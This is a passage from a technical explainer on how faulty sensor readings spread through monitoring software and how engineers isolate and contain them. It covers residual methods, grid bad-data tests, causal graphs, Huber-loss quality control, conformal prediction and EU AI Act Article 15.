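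For small single faults, the reconstruction-based method was the most accurate. For large single faults, both it and the simple rule reached 100% accuracy. When two sensors had faults of equal size, the simple rule was better overall than all three contribution methods. The squared residuals of the SPE identified the faulty pair at most 7% of the time.

Three hidden variables drove the simulated sensors, and a PCA model with three patterns isolated single faults more accurately than one with two or four. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend using all the sensors together to detect a fault, then looking at each sensor separately, unless the patterns have a clear physical meaning.

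This advice works best if faults are large compared with normal changes. Suppose the machine speeds up and the true values rise to 30, 10 and 10, each one standard deviation above its average. If the third sensor reads 7 instead of 10, it is closer to its average than the others are to theirs, so the simple rule flags the two healthy sensors. The reconstruction-based contributions are 3.7, 0.1 and 8.2, and the largest correctly identifies the third sensor as faulty.

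### How much of a drift spills over

Smearing also occurs in auto-associative models, which estimate every sensor's reading. Engineers measure it by adding an artificial drift to one sensor and observing how the estimates change:

auto-sensitivity = change in the drifting sensor's own estimate / drift

cross-sensitivity = change in another sensor's estimate / drift

At an auto-sensitivity of 1, a faulty sensor's estimate follows its reading completely, so its residual stays at zero and doesn't show the fault. In the 3:1:1 example, the first sensor's auto-sensitivity is 9/11, so its estimate follows 82% of its drift and only 18% remains in its residual. The cross-sensitivity of the other two estimates to that drift is 3/11, so 27% of it appears in the residual of each healthy sensor.

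The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 review of online monitoring compares three models on four simulated signals. The test added a drift of two standard deviations to each signal in turn. The table gives averages over the four signals.

| Model | Mean squared error, healthy data | Auto-sensitivity | Cross-sensitivity | Share of drift left in the faulty sensor's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
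| Kernel regression | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Multivariate state estimation technique | 0.082 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.077 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Kernel regression was the most accurate on healthy data and had the least spillover, but its estimates also followed the faulty sensor most closely. To isolate the faulty sensor, the last column should be much larger than the cross-sensitivity. It was 2.6 times as large for the state estimation technique but only 1.6 times as large for the other two. The NRC review warns against ranking the models from this one test. The signals had no true dependence on each other, which made the task unusually hard.

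A later volume of the NRC review tests kernel regression on data from a working nuclear plant. One model covered three sensors that measured the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. One of these sensors had an auto-sensitivity of 0.71, so only 29% of a drift would remain in its residual. The group's average cross-sensitivity was 0.31, so a healthy sensor could have just as large a residual. Another model combined nine flow and pressure sensors. Its average auto-sensitivity was 0.41 and its average cross-sensitivity was 0.11, which would make a faulty sensor much easier to tell apart from the healthy ones.

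A more accurate model is not necessarily less sensitive to faults. *Detection of Sensor Degradation Using K-means Clustering and Support Vector Regression* (Seo, Ha and colleagues, 2011) describes improvements to a model for 11 signals from the Kori nuclear plant in South Korea. The squared error on healthy data fell by 62%, but the average sensitivity to drift fell only from 0.093 to 0.091.

### Estimates that leave sensors out

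One way to stop an estimate from following its own sensor is to leave that sensor out of the model's inputs. The estimate's auto-sensitivity, or how much it follows that sensor, is then zero. The NRC review calls a model that estimates one quantity from several others "inferential."

In the original example, with readings of 11, 0 and 0, the estimate for the first sensor based on the other two is 0, so its residual is 11, the exact size of the fault. But the estimates for the healthy sensors use the faulty reading, so each has a residual of −3.3.

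The largest of these residuals can also belong to a healthy sensor. Suppose the second sensor reads 11 and the other two correctly read 0. The second sensor's residual is 11, but the first sensor's estimate is three times the average of the other two, or 16.5, so its residual is −16.5. The factor of three also magnifies ordinary noise. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first sensor's residual has a standard deviation of 2.35 and the second's has a standard deviation of 1.05. Dividing the size of each residual by its standard deviation gives 7.0 for the first sensor and 10.5 for the second, which correctly identifies the second as faulty. The squares of these numbers, 49.5 and 110, are the reconstruction-based contributions.

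With structured residuals, an engineer builds several checks, each of which ignores certain sensors, and looks at which checks fail. The table shows three checks for the 3:1:1 sensors, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the readings and a fault of 11 in each case.

| Check | Ignores | Fault in sensor 1 | Fault in sensor 2 | Fault in sensor 3 | Equal faults in 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ − x₃ | Sensor 1 | 0 | 11 | −11 | 0 |
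| x₁ − 3x₃ | Sensor 2 | 11 | 0 | −33 | −33 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | Sensor 3 | 11 | −33 | 0 | −33 |

If only one sensor is faulty, only the check that ignores it stays at zero. The last column again looks like a fault in the first sensor. But if the second sensor read 11 and the third 5, all three checks would fail, and the engineer would know that no single fault could be responsible.

Each check needs a limit to allow for noise, so a small fault can produce a misleading pattern of failed checks. With a limit of 2, a fault of 1 in the second sensor would cause only the last check to fail, and that pattern matches none of the columns.

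When only two sensors measure a quantity, the only check is to compare their readings. If one thermometer reads 10 °C and the other 40 °C, the difference is 30 degrees whether the first reads too low or the second too high. PCA gives both the same contribution, and no other calculation on these two numbers can identify the faulty thermometer. A third thermometer could make that possible, and so could earlier readings if one of the two had jumped by 30 degrees in a second.

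*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) treats this problem more generally by comparing the direction in which each fault pushes the readings with everything that normal changes and the other faults can produce together. With two thermometers in a room, a temperature change and a fault in one thermometer can together produce the same readings as a fault in the other. If the first thermometer reads 30 degrees too high, the readings are the same as if the room were 30 degrees warmer and the second thermometer read 30 degrees too low.

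The same is true of three thermometers if any number of them can be faulty at once. Engineers can use the median of three readings to identify a faulty sensor only because they assume the other two sensors are working correctly.

### Bad readings that agree with each other

Power grids have many more meters, but several errors can still be consistent with one another. A grid's state estimator usually finds bad data with the largest normalised residual test. As *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) explains, the software divides the size of each residual by its expected standard deviation. It removes the measurement with the largest result, estimates the grid's state again, and repeats this until no result exceeds the limit.

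Suppose a station receives 100 units of power and sends 60 down line A and 40 down line B, without losses. Line A has a meter at each end. The meter for incoming power and the one at the near end of line A both read 10 units too high. If every meter has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the estimator calculates 66 units for line A and 42 for line B.

| Meter | True value | Reading | Residual | Normalised residual |
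|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming power | 100 | 110 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Line A, near end | 60 | 70 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Line A, far end | 60 | 60 | −6 | 7.7 |
| Line B | 40 | 40 | −2 | 3.2 |

The largest normalised residual belongs to the healthy meter at the far end of line A. Once the software removes that meter, the remaining readings fit perfectly, because 110 equals 70 plus 40. Their residuals are all zero, so the test stops. The estimate for line A is now 10 units too high, up from 6 before the removal.

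Grid engineers call such errors interacting, because each affects the other's residual, and conforming, because they agree. If the incoming-power meter had read 10 units too low instead, the errors would have conflicted, and the test would have correctly removed the near-end meter first. The three remaining meters would then have tied in the test, because only one check connects them.

*SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) tested pairs of conflicting and agreeing errors on a simulated grid with three nodes. The normalised residual test found both errors when they conflicted but neither when they agreed. The paper's own method found the errors in both cases. It estimates the grid's state and identifies the bad measurements together, instead of removing suspect measurements one at a time.

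This is encouraging, but it is a single small example, and the method needs enough healthy meters to contradict the false ones. At the station with lines A and B, a method that minimized the number of bad readings would still identify the far-end meter as faulty, because that explanation requires only one fault and the true one requires two. More meters at the far end of line A would help, but a second meter on line B would not, because the false readings agree with the true flow there.

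### What depends on what, and what went wrong first

An engineer who knows how errors travel can work backwards from the symptoms. For computational dependence, this knowledge should already exist, because somebody designed the software. On Lion Air 610, a diagram of which function used which input would have shown that the false speeds, the shaking control column and the "feel" warning all depended on the left vane. Other parts might also have affected several of the symptoms, but the diagram would have given the engineer in Jakarta a reason to suspect the vane.

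Physical dependence is harder to map. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2002) start from a causal map of a simulated chemical plant. A plant engineer can draw such a map and check it against correlations in normal data. The software then tests whether each variable's recent behaviour has changed, and whether the usual relation between each cause and effect on the map still holds. If a cause and its effect have both changed and their usual relation no longer holds, the software adds the link between them to the fault's path. The path and the size of the changes help engineers find the fault's origin.

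Testing relations separately is useful because an error can spread from one part of a system to another without changing the relation between them. If a pump slows down, the flow from it falls as expected, so the flow meter's unusual reading is correct. If the flow meter fails, its reading no longer matches the pump's speed. But the mismatch alone does not show whether the meter or the speed sensor is wrong, and the same problem applies to every pair of linked sensors.

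The order in which streams go wrong can narrow the search. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) looks for the components that were first to show a persistent symptom. It counts a diagnosis as correct if the true cause is anywhere in this earliest group, including ties. A high score therefore means the cause is on a shortlist, which may also contain several healthy components.

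The first alarm can also come from a stream that the faulty sensor has misled. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.1 units an hour, and the whole error reaches a second stream two hours later. If the alarm limit is 5 units for the first stream and 1 for the second, the second stream's alarm sounds after 12 hours and the first stream's after 50. Software can reduce this problem by estimating when each drift began instead of comparing alarm times. This also requires accurate clocks and frequent readings, since two errors that start a minute apart look simultaneous in hourly data.

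A causal graph can also be used before a fault occurs, to limit its spillover. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a graph with time delays to indicate which past variables are most relevant for predicting each sensor, so that not every sensor can freely influence the others' predictions. This is meant to distinguish the first anomaly from its later effects. However, if the graph leaves out a real link, an ordinary effect of one variable on another may look like a new fault.

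### Learned graphs are not maps of causes

Many recent systems learn the graph from data, often with a test called Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other's future. Suppose a fast and a slow thermometer hang in the same tank. When the water warms up, the fast one responds first, so its past readings help forecast the slow one's, and the learned graph gets an arrow from fast to slow. But the water causes both readings, so the arrow shows only that one helps predict the other. If the slow thermometer fails, a program that follows the arrow backwards may wrongly identify the fast one as faulty.

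A learned graph may still help a model find faults like those in its training data. *DySR-GNN* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026) tested this on a car test bench, where software controls a simulated vehicle. Faults affected one or two of four signals (accelerator pedal, steering angle, engine speed and throttle) and spread from there. The researchers note that the signal that deviates most is not necessarily where the fault began.

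Their graph network encodes each of 30 signals, links similar encodings and draws a new graph for every two-second window. It had to name every faulty signal and no others. With nine recordings and three training runs for each, there were 27 tests:

| Model | Exactly right, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Network without a graph | 2 |
| Graph network, fixed links | 18 |
| Graph network, fixed links and attention | 20 |
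| Graph network, new links for each window | 23 |

The top score of 85% is promising, but nine recordings are too few to establish that changing the links helps, and none of the comparisons with the fixed graphs was statistically significant. The poor result without a graph is also hard to interpret, because part of the graph networks' advantage may come from encoding each signal separately and scoring each candidate from its own encoding.

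The task was also easier than real diagnosis. The network received only data from periods with a fault and chose among four known locations, so it could not have identified a fault anywhere else. Ouarrad and colleagues state that the links represent statistical relationships, not causes.

Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, start from the opposite assumption, that all the sensors are healthy and something in the plant has broken. A leaking pipe, for example, can make several working sensors show unusual values. Their system learns a Granger graph from normal data and then works in four steps:

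1. It marks the sensors with the most anomalies as symptoms.
2. From each symptom, it follows the links backwards until it reaches a sensor without symptoms, and collects the links along the way.
3. It finds the smallest sets of links that include at least one from every symptom's collection.
4. It retrains part of the network on data from the faulty period and ranks these sets by how much the weights of their links have changed.

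In a simulated chemical plant with a sticking cooling valve, the symptoms appeared in the reactor's temperature and in the temperature and flow of its cooling water. The top-ranked link, from cooling water flow to reactor temperature, had changed in weight by 0.34, compared with 0.15 for the next candidates. The result is sensible, but the paper presents only three such cases and no overall success rate. The system also needs enough data from after the fault to retrain the network, so it cannot produce a result immediately.

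If the reactor's thermometer had stuck at one reading, the same method would have looked for a fault in the cooling system. Ozgunay and colleagues plan to allow for faulty sensors in future work. Until then, someone has to decide whether the fault is in the sensors or the plant before choosing a method, and the readings may not show which.

### When the effect feeds back to the cause

Feedback can make the faulty sensor look like the only normal one. Suppose the level in a water tank should be 250 cm, and its gauge starts to read 10 cm too high. The software advises the operator to pump water out until the gauge shows 250 cm again, which lowers the true level to 240 cm. The gauge now looks normal, while the pump's running time, the outflow and the pressure at the bottom of the tank are all unusual, although the sensors that measure them are correct. A rule that flags the most unusual reading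 would therefore flag one of these correct sensors instead of the faulty gauge.

Automatic control has the same effect. Chiang and Braatz note that control loops often return variables to their targets soon after a fault begins, even though the fault persists, which can disguise it and mislead diagnostic software. In the tank, the flow meters would still show 10 cm more water leaving than the gauge can account for. This check works because it adds up the flows since before the fault.

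When two estimates pass errors back and forth, the sizes of the errors may not show where they started. In the example of pipe sections A and B, which pass half of their errors to each other, the faulty gauge in A led to lasting errors of 12.7 units in A and 6.3 in B. An engineer who knows both gains, here one half each, can subtract the error each section receives from the other. A receives half of 6.3, or about 3.2, which leaves 9.5 units that started in A. B receives half of 12.7, or about 6.3, which leaves nothing that started in B, so the fault is in A.

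If the gains are unknown, a fault at B explains the final errors as well as a fault at A does. Suppose each section passes on twice its error instead of half. A's error of 12.7 is twice B's, so B's error accounts for all of it and no fault enters at A. B's error should then be twice A's, or 25.3, but it is 6.3, so a fault of −19 must enter at B.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) shows that, despite this ambiguity, an analysis can narrow the search when the relations are linear and the graph is not known in advance. The resulting shortlist contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that lie on a loop with them. For the pipeline, the shortlist is A and B.

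Readings from the moment of the fault could show which sensor is faulty, because only A is wrong in the first step and B's error appears in the second. The alternative gains would also make the errors grow without limit instead of settling. Schkoda's result requires a strong disturbance that spreads by the same equations as in normal operation. Those equations no longer hold if a correction reaches its limit or an operator shuts a valve because of the false reading.

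## How can a suspect reading be kept out of the advice?

A system often has to keep a suspect reading from affecting its advice, a step called containment, before anyone knows for certain that the sensor is faulty. Deleting the reading is seldom enough, because the software may already have used it to correct other data streams or stored results that depend on it.

### Five steps on a gas pipeline

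Containment works best as a sequence:

1. Mark the reading as suspect, but keep the original value.
2. Stop using it to correct other streams or to update anything the software stores.
3. Recompute every result that depended on it, going back to before the fault began.
4. Check whether the advice changes.
5. Continue as normal, show the advice with reduced confidence, or withhold it.

In the leak-detection example, a pressure gauge that reads 20% too high raises the computed leak from 1 unit to 10.5, which sets off the alarm because its threshold is 5. If the software marks the gauge as suspect and stops using it, the flow formula still needs a pressure, so the software estimates one from a nearby gauge. If the estimate is right, the computed inflow falls from 109.5 to 100, the leak falls to 1, and the alarm stops.

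This assumes that the inlet gauge is faulty. Isolation often produces only a shortlist of suspects. The software can then replace each suspect reading in turn and compare the resulting advice. Suppose it has good estimates of both the inlet and the outlet pressure. Replacing the inlet reading gives a leak of 1, while replacing the outlet reading leaves it at 10.5. Because the advice depends on which gauge is faulty, someone has to check the gauges.

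If 10 units were really leaking, the two results would be 10 and 19.5. Both are above the alarm threshold, so the operator could act on the leak before anyone identified the faulty gauge.

### What a deleted reading leaves behind

Yang and colleagues note that an early error can alter the inputs, internal states or decisions that later stages depend on. Deleting a reading corrects the inputs, but not any internal states or decisions it has already altered.

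The running total of gas in the pipe is an internal state, so the nonexistent units that the faulty gauge added remain in the total after a technician replaces the gauge, unless the software has some other way to correct it.

A Kalman filter has the same problem. In the water-tank example, 100 hours of drift in the gauge left the filter's estimate 9.7 cm too high. If the software then excluded the gauge, the filter would keep adding the changes measured by the flow meters to the wrong level, and it would reject the first readings from a working replacement gauge.

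The software should instead go back to the last estimate from before the drift and replay the 100 hours using only the flow meters. Each hour adds 0.25 to the variance, which rises from 0.75 to about 26, a standard deviation of about 5 cm. This estimate is much less precise, but it is free of the gauge's error. Because its variance is large, the filter will move the estimate about 90% of the way towards the new gauge's first reading.

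The replay has to go back to when the fault began. A CUSUM test on the filter's innovations would need roughly 110 hours to detect this drift, so replaying only from the alarm would keep nearly all of the error. If nobody knows when the fault began, the last calibration or other independent check is a safer starting point.

Recomputing results in software cannot undo actions that people have already taken. If an operator closed a valve because of the false leak, the flow really changed, and the later flow readings are correct. Deleting them as consequences of the fault would remove good data.

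### Records of where data came from

To recompute the affected results, the software needs a record of which ones used the reading. This data-origin record, also called provenance or lineage, lists the readings used to produce each result, when the sensors took them, and which calibration and software version the system applied.

On the hospital ward, for example, the system could store each finger pressure value with the ID number of the arm-cuff calibration it depends on. If the cuff turns out to read 15 mmHg too high, a search for that number will find every affected pressure value, and a second search will find the risk scores based on those values.

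These records take up less storage than one might expect. A finger sensor that takes 100 readings a second produces 8.6 million values a day, but all the values between two calibrations can share one entry. The original readings take more space, but the system has to keep them because it cannot reverse every calculation. If the software caps pressure at 5% above normal and stores only the capped value, nobody can later tell whether the gauge read 6% or 60% too high.

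Origin records also help if the system retrains on its own history. Without them, false readings could enter the data that define normal operation, and a detector trained on those data might accept the same fault next time.

### Excluding or down-weighting a reading

The simplest response to a suspect reading is to exclude it. This works well for gross errors when enough other data remain, but the limit for exclusion becomes very important, because a slight difference can decide whether a reading counts in full or is ignored.

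The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compares observations with a short-range forecast before using them. According to *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, the centre would typically reject a surface pressure reading that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals. This is usually reasonable, but near the centre of an extreme cyclone the forecast itself may be wrong by more than that, so the check could reject a correct reading.

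In a storm over France on 27 December 1999, for example, the model's pressure was 970 hPa, while observations showed 963.5 hPa. According to ECMWF slides, neighbouring stations supported the low readings.

A Huber loss reduces the influence of unusual readings without removing them. An estimator normally looks for the value that minimises the sum of squared residuals, so a large residual has a very large effect. The Computational Science Lab (2018) at Virginia Tech gives the Huber loss as

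L(a) = ½a² if |a| ≤ τ, and τ(|a| − ½τ) otherwise

Here a is the residual, measured in standard deviations from here on, and τ is a threshold. The loss is the ordinary squared loss when |a| is at most τ. Beyond τ the loss grows linearly, so a reading's influence on the estimate stops increasing. This has the same effect as multiplying the reading's weight by τ/|a|.

The table applies this to a simplified storm. The forecast is 970 hPa, the forecast and every station have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 hPa, and τ is 1.

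| Method | One station reads 963.5 | Four stations read 963.5 | One broken station reads 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude readings more than 4 hPa away | 970 | 970 | 970 |
| Huber loss on the stations | 969 | 966 | 969 |
| Ordinary weighting | 966.8 | 964.8 | 935 |

With the Huber loss, one broken station can move the estimate by only 1 hPa, but four stations that agree can move it by 4 hPa. Exclusion tests each reading separately, so agreement between stations has no effect. The drawback of the Huber loss is that four stations with a common fault would have the same influence as four correct ones.

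The Huber loss allowed ECMWF to loosen its limit for rejecting readings outright from about 5 standard deviations to 15, according to Tavolato and Isaksen's *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (2010). The centre therefore gives odd readings partial weight and excludes absurd ones. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* reports that the overall effect was positive compared with the previous method, which gave outliers virtually no weight.

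Down-weighting does little against a slow drift. The drifting tank gauge had an average innovation of only 0.2 standard deviations, so a Huber loss would usually have given it full weight.

### Replacing a sensor with an estimate

Sometimes software cannot leave a reading out. The flow formula needs a pressure, and many trained models need a value for every input. In these cases, a virtual sensor can estimate the missing reading from other measurements.

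Tipireddy, Lerchen and Ramuhalli (2017), in *Virtual sensors for robust on-line monitoring (OLM) and Diagnostics*, built a virtual sensor for nuclear plants, where an unscheduled shutdown to recalibrate or replace a sensor can be expensive. Their Gaussian process model uses backup and nearby sensors to estimate what the faulty sensor should read, and gives an uncertainty range. On data from a cooling-water test loop, it predicted the correct measurements for a faulty sensor. They intend it to stand in only for a short time, until staff can safely recalibrate the real sensor.

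Brandt and colleagues tested a cruder replacement, the channel's average from the training data. It worked best with the transformer trained by sensor dropout, but that training had already made the model less accurate with healthy sensors. Measured against the ordinary transformer with healthy sensors, the errors compare as follows:

| Model and situation | Average error relative to the ordinary model with healthy sensors |
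|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one undetected fault | +72% |
| Dropout-trained model, all sensors healthy | +27% |
| Dropout-trained model, faulty channel replaced by its average | +31% |

If these averages held in practice, always using the dropout-trained model would work better than always using the ordinary model only if a sensor were faulty more than about 40% of the time. It would make more sense to run the ordinary model and switch to the dropout-trained one when a detector flags a fault. However, the test assumed a reliable detector. If the detector missed a fault, the faulty reading would still reach the ordinary model.

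### Why a replacement adds no evidence

A value estimated from other sensors contains no new measurement, so treating it as a separate reading counts the same data twice. Suppose two thermometers each have an error variance of 1, and software replaces a broken third one with their average. The average of all three values still has an error variance of 0.5, but software that treated them as independent would calculate 0.33.

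A replacement also cannot serve as a third vote. If the two real thermometers read 10 °C and 40 °C, the replacement is 25 °C. The median of the three values is then the replacement itself, which may be far from the true temperature.

On the pipeline, a replacement reading could even hide the leak. Suppose engineers train a virtual sensor on days without leaks, when inflow equals outflow. If it estimates the missing inlet pressure from the outflow of 99, the estimate will follow the leak-free pattern and make the inflow 99 as well. The estimated pressure is only 2% below the true one, but the computed leak is now zero. Tests on other leak-free days would not reveal this flaw.

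A value that replaces a suspect reading therefore needs a record of where it came from. A leak detector should use the value only if it was estimated without relying on the flow balance that the detector is meant to check.

### When to withhold the advice

Even a sound replacement value is less certain than a reading from a working sensor, so the software can check whether all values in the plausible range lead to the same advice. The table shows this check for the pipeline, where the alarm threshold is 5 units.

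| True leak | Accuracy of the replacement pressure | Range of the computed leak | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2% | 0 to 2 | No alarm |
| 1 | ±10% | −4.1 to 5.9 | Uncertain |
| 10 | ±2% | 9 to 11 | Alarm |
| 10 | ±10% | 4.9 to 14.9 | Uncertain |

With a replacement accurate to 2%, the system can continue in both cases, because the remaining error does not affect the decision. In the uncertain cases it could abstain, giving no recommendation and referring the case for a manual check. Boeing's revised MCAS similarly stays off when the two vanes disagree.

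Whether the system should abstain depends on how much worse wrong advice is than a manual check. If wrong advice is 100 times as bad, a check is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but if it is only twice as bad, the chance has to exceed 50%. A system that abstains too readily is not very useful, because the manual checks take up the time it was supposed to save.

When missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, software can act on the worst plausible value instead of abstaining. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override if any path within the predicted range would break a safety rule. A pipeline monitor that worked this way would sound the alarm in both uncertain cases.

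A system that abstains also has to show that it is abstaining. Otherwise people may take its silence as a sign that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

### Conformal prediction

These ranges are useful only if they are accurate. Conformal prediction derives a range from a model's past errors. In the "split" version, developers measure the model's errors on data held out from training. Suppose they have 99 errors and want 90% coverage, meaning the range should contain the true value 90% of the time. They sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest as the margin, which the software adds to and subtracts from each new prediction.

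This works for any error distribution, as long as the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

A sensor fault breaks this assumption. Suppose the margin for the leak is 1.5 units. With the faulty gauge, the software reports a leak of 9 to 12 units when the true leak is 1. The range is no wider than usual, because its width comes from the model's errors when the gauge worked. According to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), the range can miss the true value with a probability close to one after a sudden, unexpected shift.

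Forecasts can have good coverage overall but poor coverage in the situations that matter most. *When Sensors Fail* (Huang and Chang, 2026) examined forecasts with a 90% coverage target on records from air-quality and traffic sensors. The forecasting model used the last 12 readings. During a long gap, when a sensor had been missing for more than 12 readings, the model had no recent data from it.

| Records | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage after a long gap |
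|---|---|---|
| AQI-36, air quality | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| AQI-437, air quality | 91.9% | 79.3% |
| METR-LA, traffic | 89.3% | 86.4% |

The overall figures look fine because long gaps make up only part of the data. The two air-quality datasets share stations, so neither independently confirms the other.

The traffic result is uncertain because Huang and Chang could check only 7.6% of the forecasts made after long gaps. In the other cases, the true reading was missing too. They did not fill in the missing readings with estimates, since that would have meant checking one estimate against another. The true coverage could be anywhere from about 7%, if all the unchecked forecasts were wrong, to about 99%, if they were all right.

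A stricter statistical test, which allowed for dependence between sensors and over time, was inconclusive in 26 of 30 checks and had no data for the other 4. The gaps in the table therefore describe these records and do not prove a general shortfall. They also come from missing readings, and an undetected false reading could be worse.

One remedy is to widen the ranges in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* notes that this can preserve coverage if the new data differ from the old by no more than an assumed amount. This helps with moderate changes, but a designer who allowed for a 2% pressure error would have no guarantee if the error were 20%. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the ranges after they miss the true values. It needs those values soon afterwards, but the truth about a pipeline leak may stay unknown for days.

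Once the software substitutes another value for a faulty gauge's reading, its inputs no longer depend on how the gauge failed. Developers can therefore make the same substitution in old data from when the gauge worked, measure the resulting errors, and calculate a separate, wider margin of error for use without the gauge. Huang and Chang also propose deliberately removing readings from data for controlled comparisons, because the true values remain available. The wider margin is reliable only if the fault is detected and conditions resemble those in the old data.

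### When losing a sensor makes the advice late

Excluding a sensor can also change when the advice arrives. If an alarm requires several sensors to confirm a danger, it can't sound until the last required confirmation comes in. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) calculates this effect for a simulated command-and-control system that monitors the approach to a port.

The system has six sources: radar, a daylight camera, an infrared camera, underwater microphones, a drone and radio reports from ships. An alarm requires data from any five of them. The data should be no more than 6.49 seconds old, the time a boat takes to travel 100 metres at about 30 knots.

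The radar, cameras and microphones always meet this limit. The ships' reports are recent enough only 55% of the time, and the drone's data 69% of the time. With all six sources working, the alarm needs recent data from at least one of these two slow sources. The system therefore misses its limit when both are too old, which happens 45% × 31% = 14% of the time.

If the daylight camera fails, only five sources are left, and the rule still requires five. Both slow sources must then be recent, which happens 55% × 69% = 38% of the time.

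| Source lost | Average age of the data | Chance of missing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 seconds | 14% |
| Ships' radio reports | 5.2 seconds | 31% |
| Daylight camera | 7.1 seconds | 62% |

The camera was valuable because its speed usually saved the system from waiting for both slow sources. It had seemed unimportant because the two cameras together determined the age of the data in only 2.1% of decisions. (Monzon Baeza also gives 2.1% for the daylight camera alone, but the sensor timings in the paper imply about 0.6%.)

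After losing the camera, the system could require four sources out of five. This would bring the chance of missing the limit back to 14%, but the weaker rule could produce more false alarms. If the rule required all six sources, the alarm would never sound without the camera. Designers should therefore work out in advance how losing each sensor would affect each rule.

A source that drops out occasionally is harder to notice. When the drone's link was available only 70% of the time, the average age of the data rose from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, but the chance of exceeding the age limit rose from 14% to 24%. Monzon Baeza recommends setting requirements for that chance instead of the average age, and showing operators the age of the data as a fraction of the limit.

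These results come from a simulation without operational data. Some of the timings are assumed, including those for the cameras and the drone. The calculation also treats the sources as independent, but sensors that share a radio link could all be late at once.

### Real events that look like faults

Replacing a suspect reading can also suppress a correct alarm. Suppose the inlet pressure really rises by 20% and the pipe springs a leak. The true inflow is 109.5 units an hour and the outflow is 99, so 10.5 units an hour are escaping. If the software treats the high reading as a sensor fault and replaces it with the normal value, the computed leak falls to 1 and the alarm stops.

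Both meters show the same readings as in the example with the faulty gauge. The two cases can be told apart only with other evidence, such as a second pressure gauge or the compressor's speed. Until it is available, the software should show both results, a leak of 10.5 with the suspect reading and 1 without it.

Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of discarding a real event, but if the software waits for three more hourly readings before it relies on the pressure gauge, over 30 units of gas will escape.

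The software can stop a reading from updating stored values as soon as the reading looks suspect, because it can replay the reading later if it turns out to be right. Turning off an alarm is harder to undo, because it could delay the response to a real leak, and the lost time can't be recovered. It is therefore reasonable to leave the alarm on until someone has checked the reading.

### Letting a sensor back in

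A sensor that looks normal again may still be faulty. If one in ten of its readings is wrong at random, it has a 35% chance of passing ten checks in a row. Requiring 50 passes in a row cuts the chance to 0.5%, but it also excludes a healthy sensor for longer. The flight computers on Qantas 72 avoided this problem by rejecting a unit for the rest of the flight, though only if a single spike lasted more than a second.

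The comparison also has to cover a range of values. A water gauge stuck at 250 cm will agree with a correct estimate whenever the tank is at that level, so the software should not use the gauge again until its readings have followed a real rise or fall. A biased gauge may be off at every level, so a good test for it is calibration against a known value.

The estimate a sensor is compared with must not contain that sensor's own error. If the software compared both gauges in the water tank with the filter's distorted estimate, it would readmit the faulty gauge and keep the healthy one out.

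It also helps to make the limit for readmission stricter than the one for exclusion. For example, a system could exclude a sensor when its residual exceeds three standard deviations, but readmit it only after the residual has stayed below two for a while. With a single limit, a sensor whose residual hovers near it could be excluded and readmitted repeatedly, and the advice might change each time.

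### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Most of the rules for these systems do not apply yet. The requirement covers problems inside the system and in its surroundings, so it can include a faulty sensor. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures.

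The article mentions redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It does not require a particular method, such as voting or abstention, or set a maximum error. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If that accuracy was measured with healthy sensors, it could look good but be little guide to how the system handles a fault.

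Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A model that retrains on estimates distorted by a faulty sensor could create such a feedback loop.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The dates below appear in the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

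| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including some for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A leak detector for a gas network could fall under the earlier date, and software in a hospital monitor under the later one, if they qualify as high-risk. For machinery, the amendment instead instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation. Those requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

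Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An older leak detector at a private company could therefore stay in service for years without having to meet Article 15.

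## Can the people who receive the advice catch the error?

If the software lets a faulty reading affect its advice, the person who receives that advice has the last chance to catch the error. On the hospital ward, that person is the nurse, whose four displays all look reassuring but depend on the arm cuff's faulty gauge.

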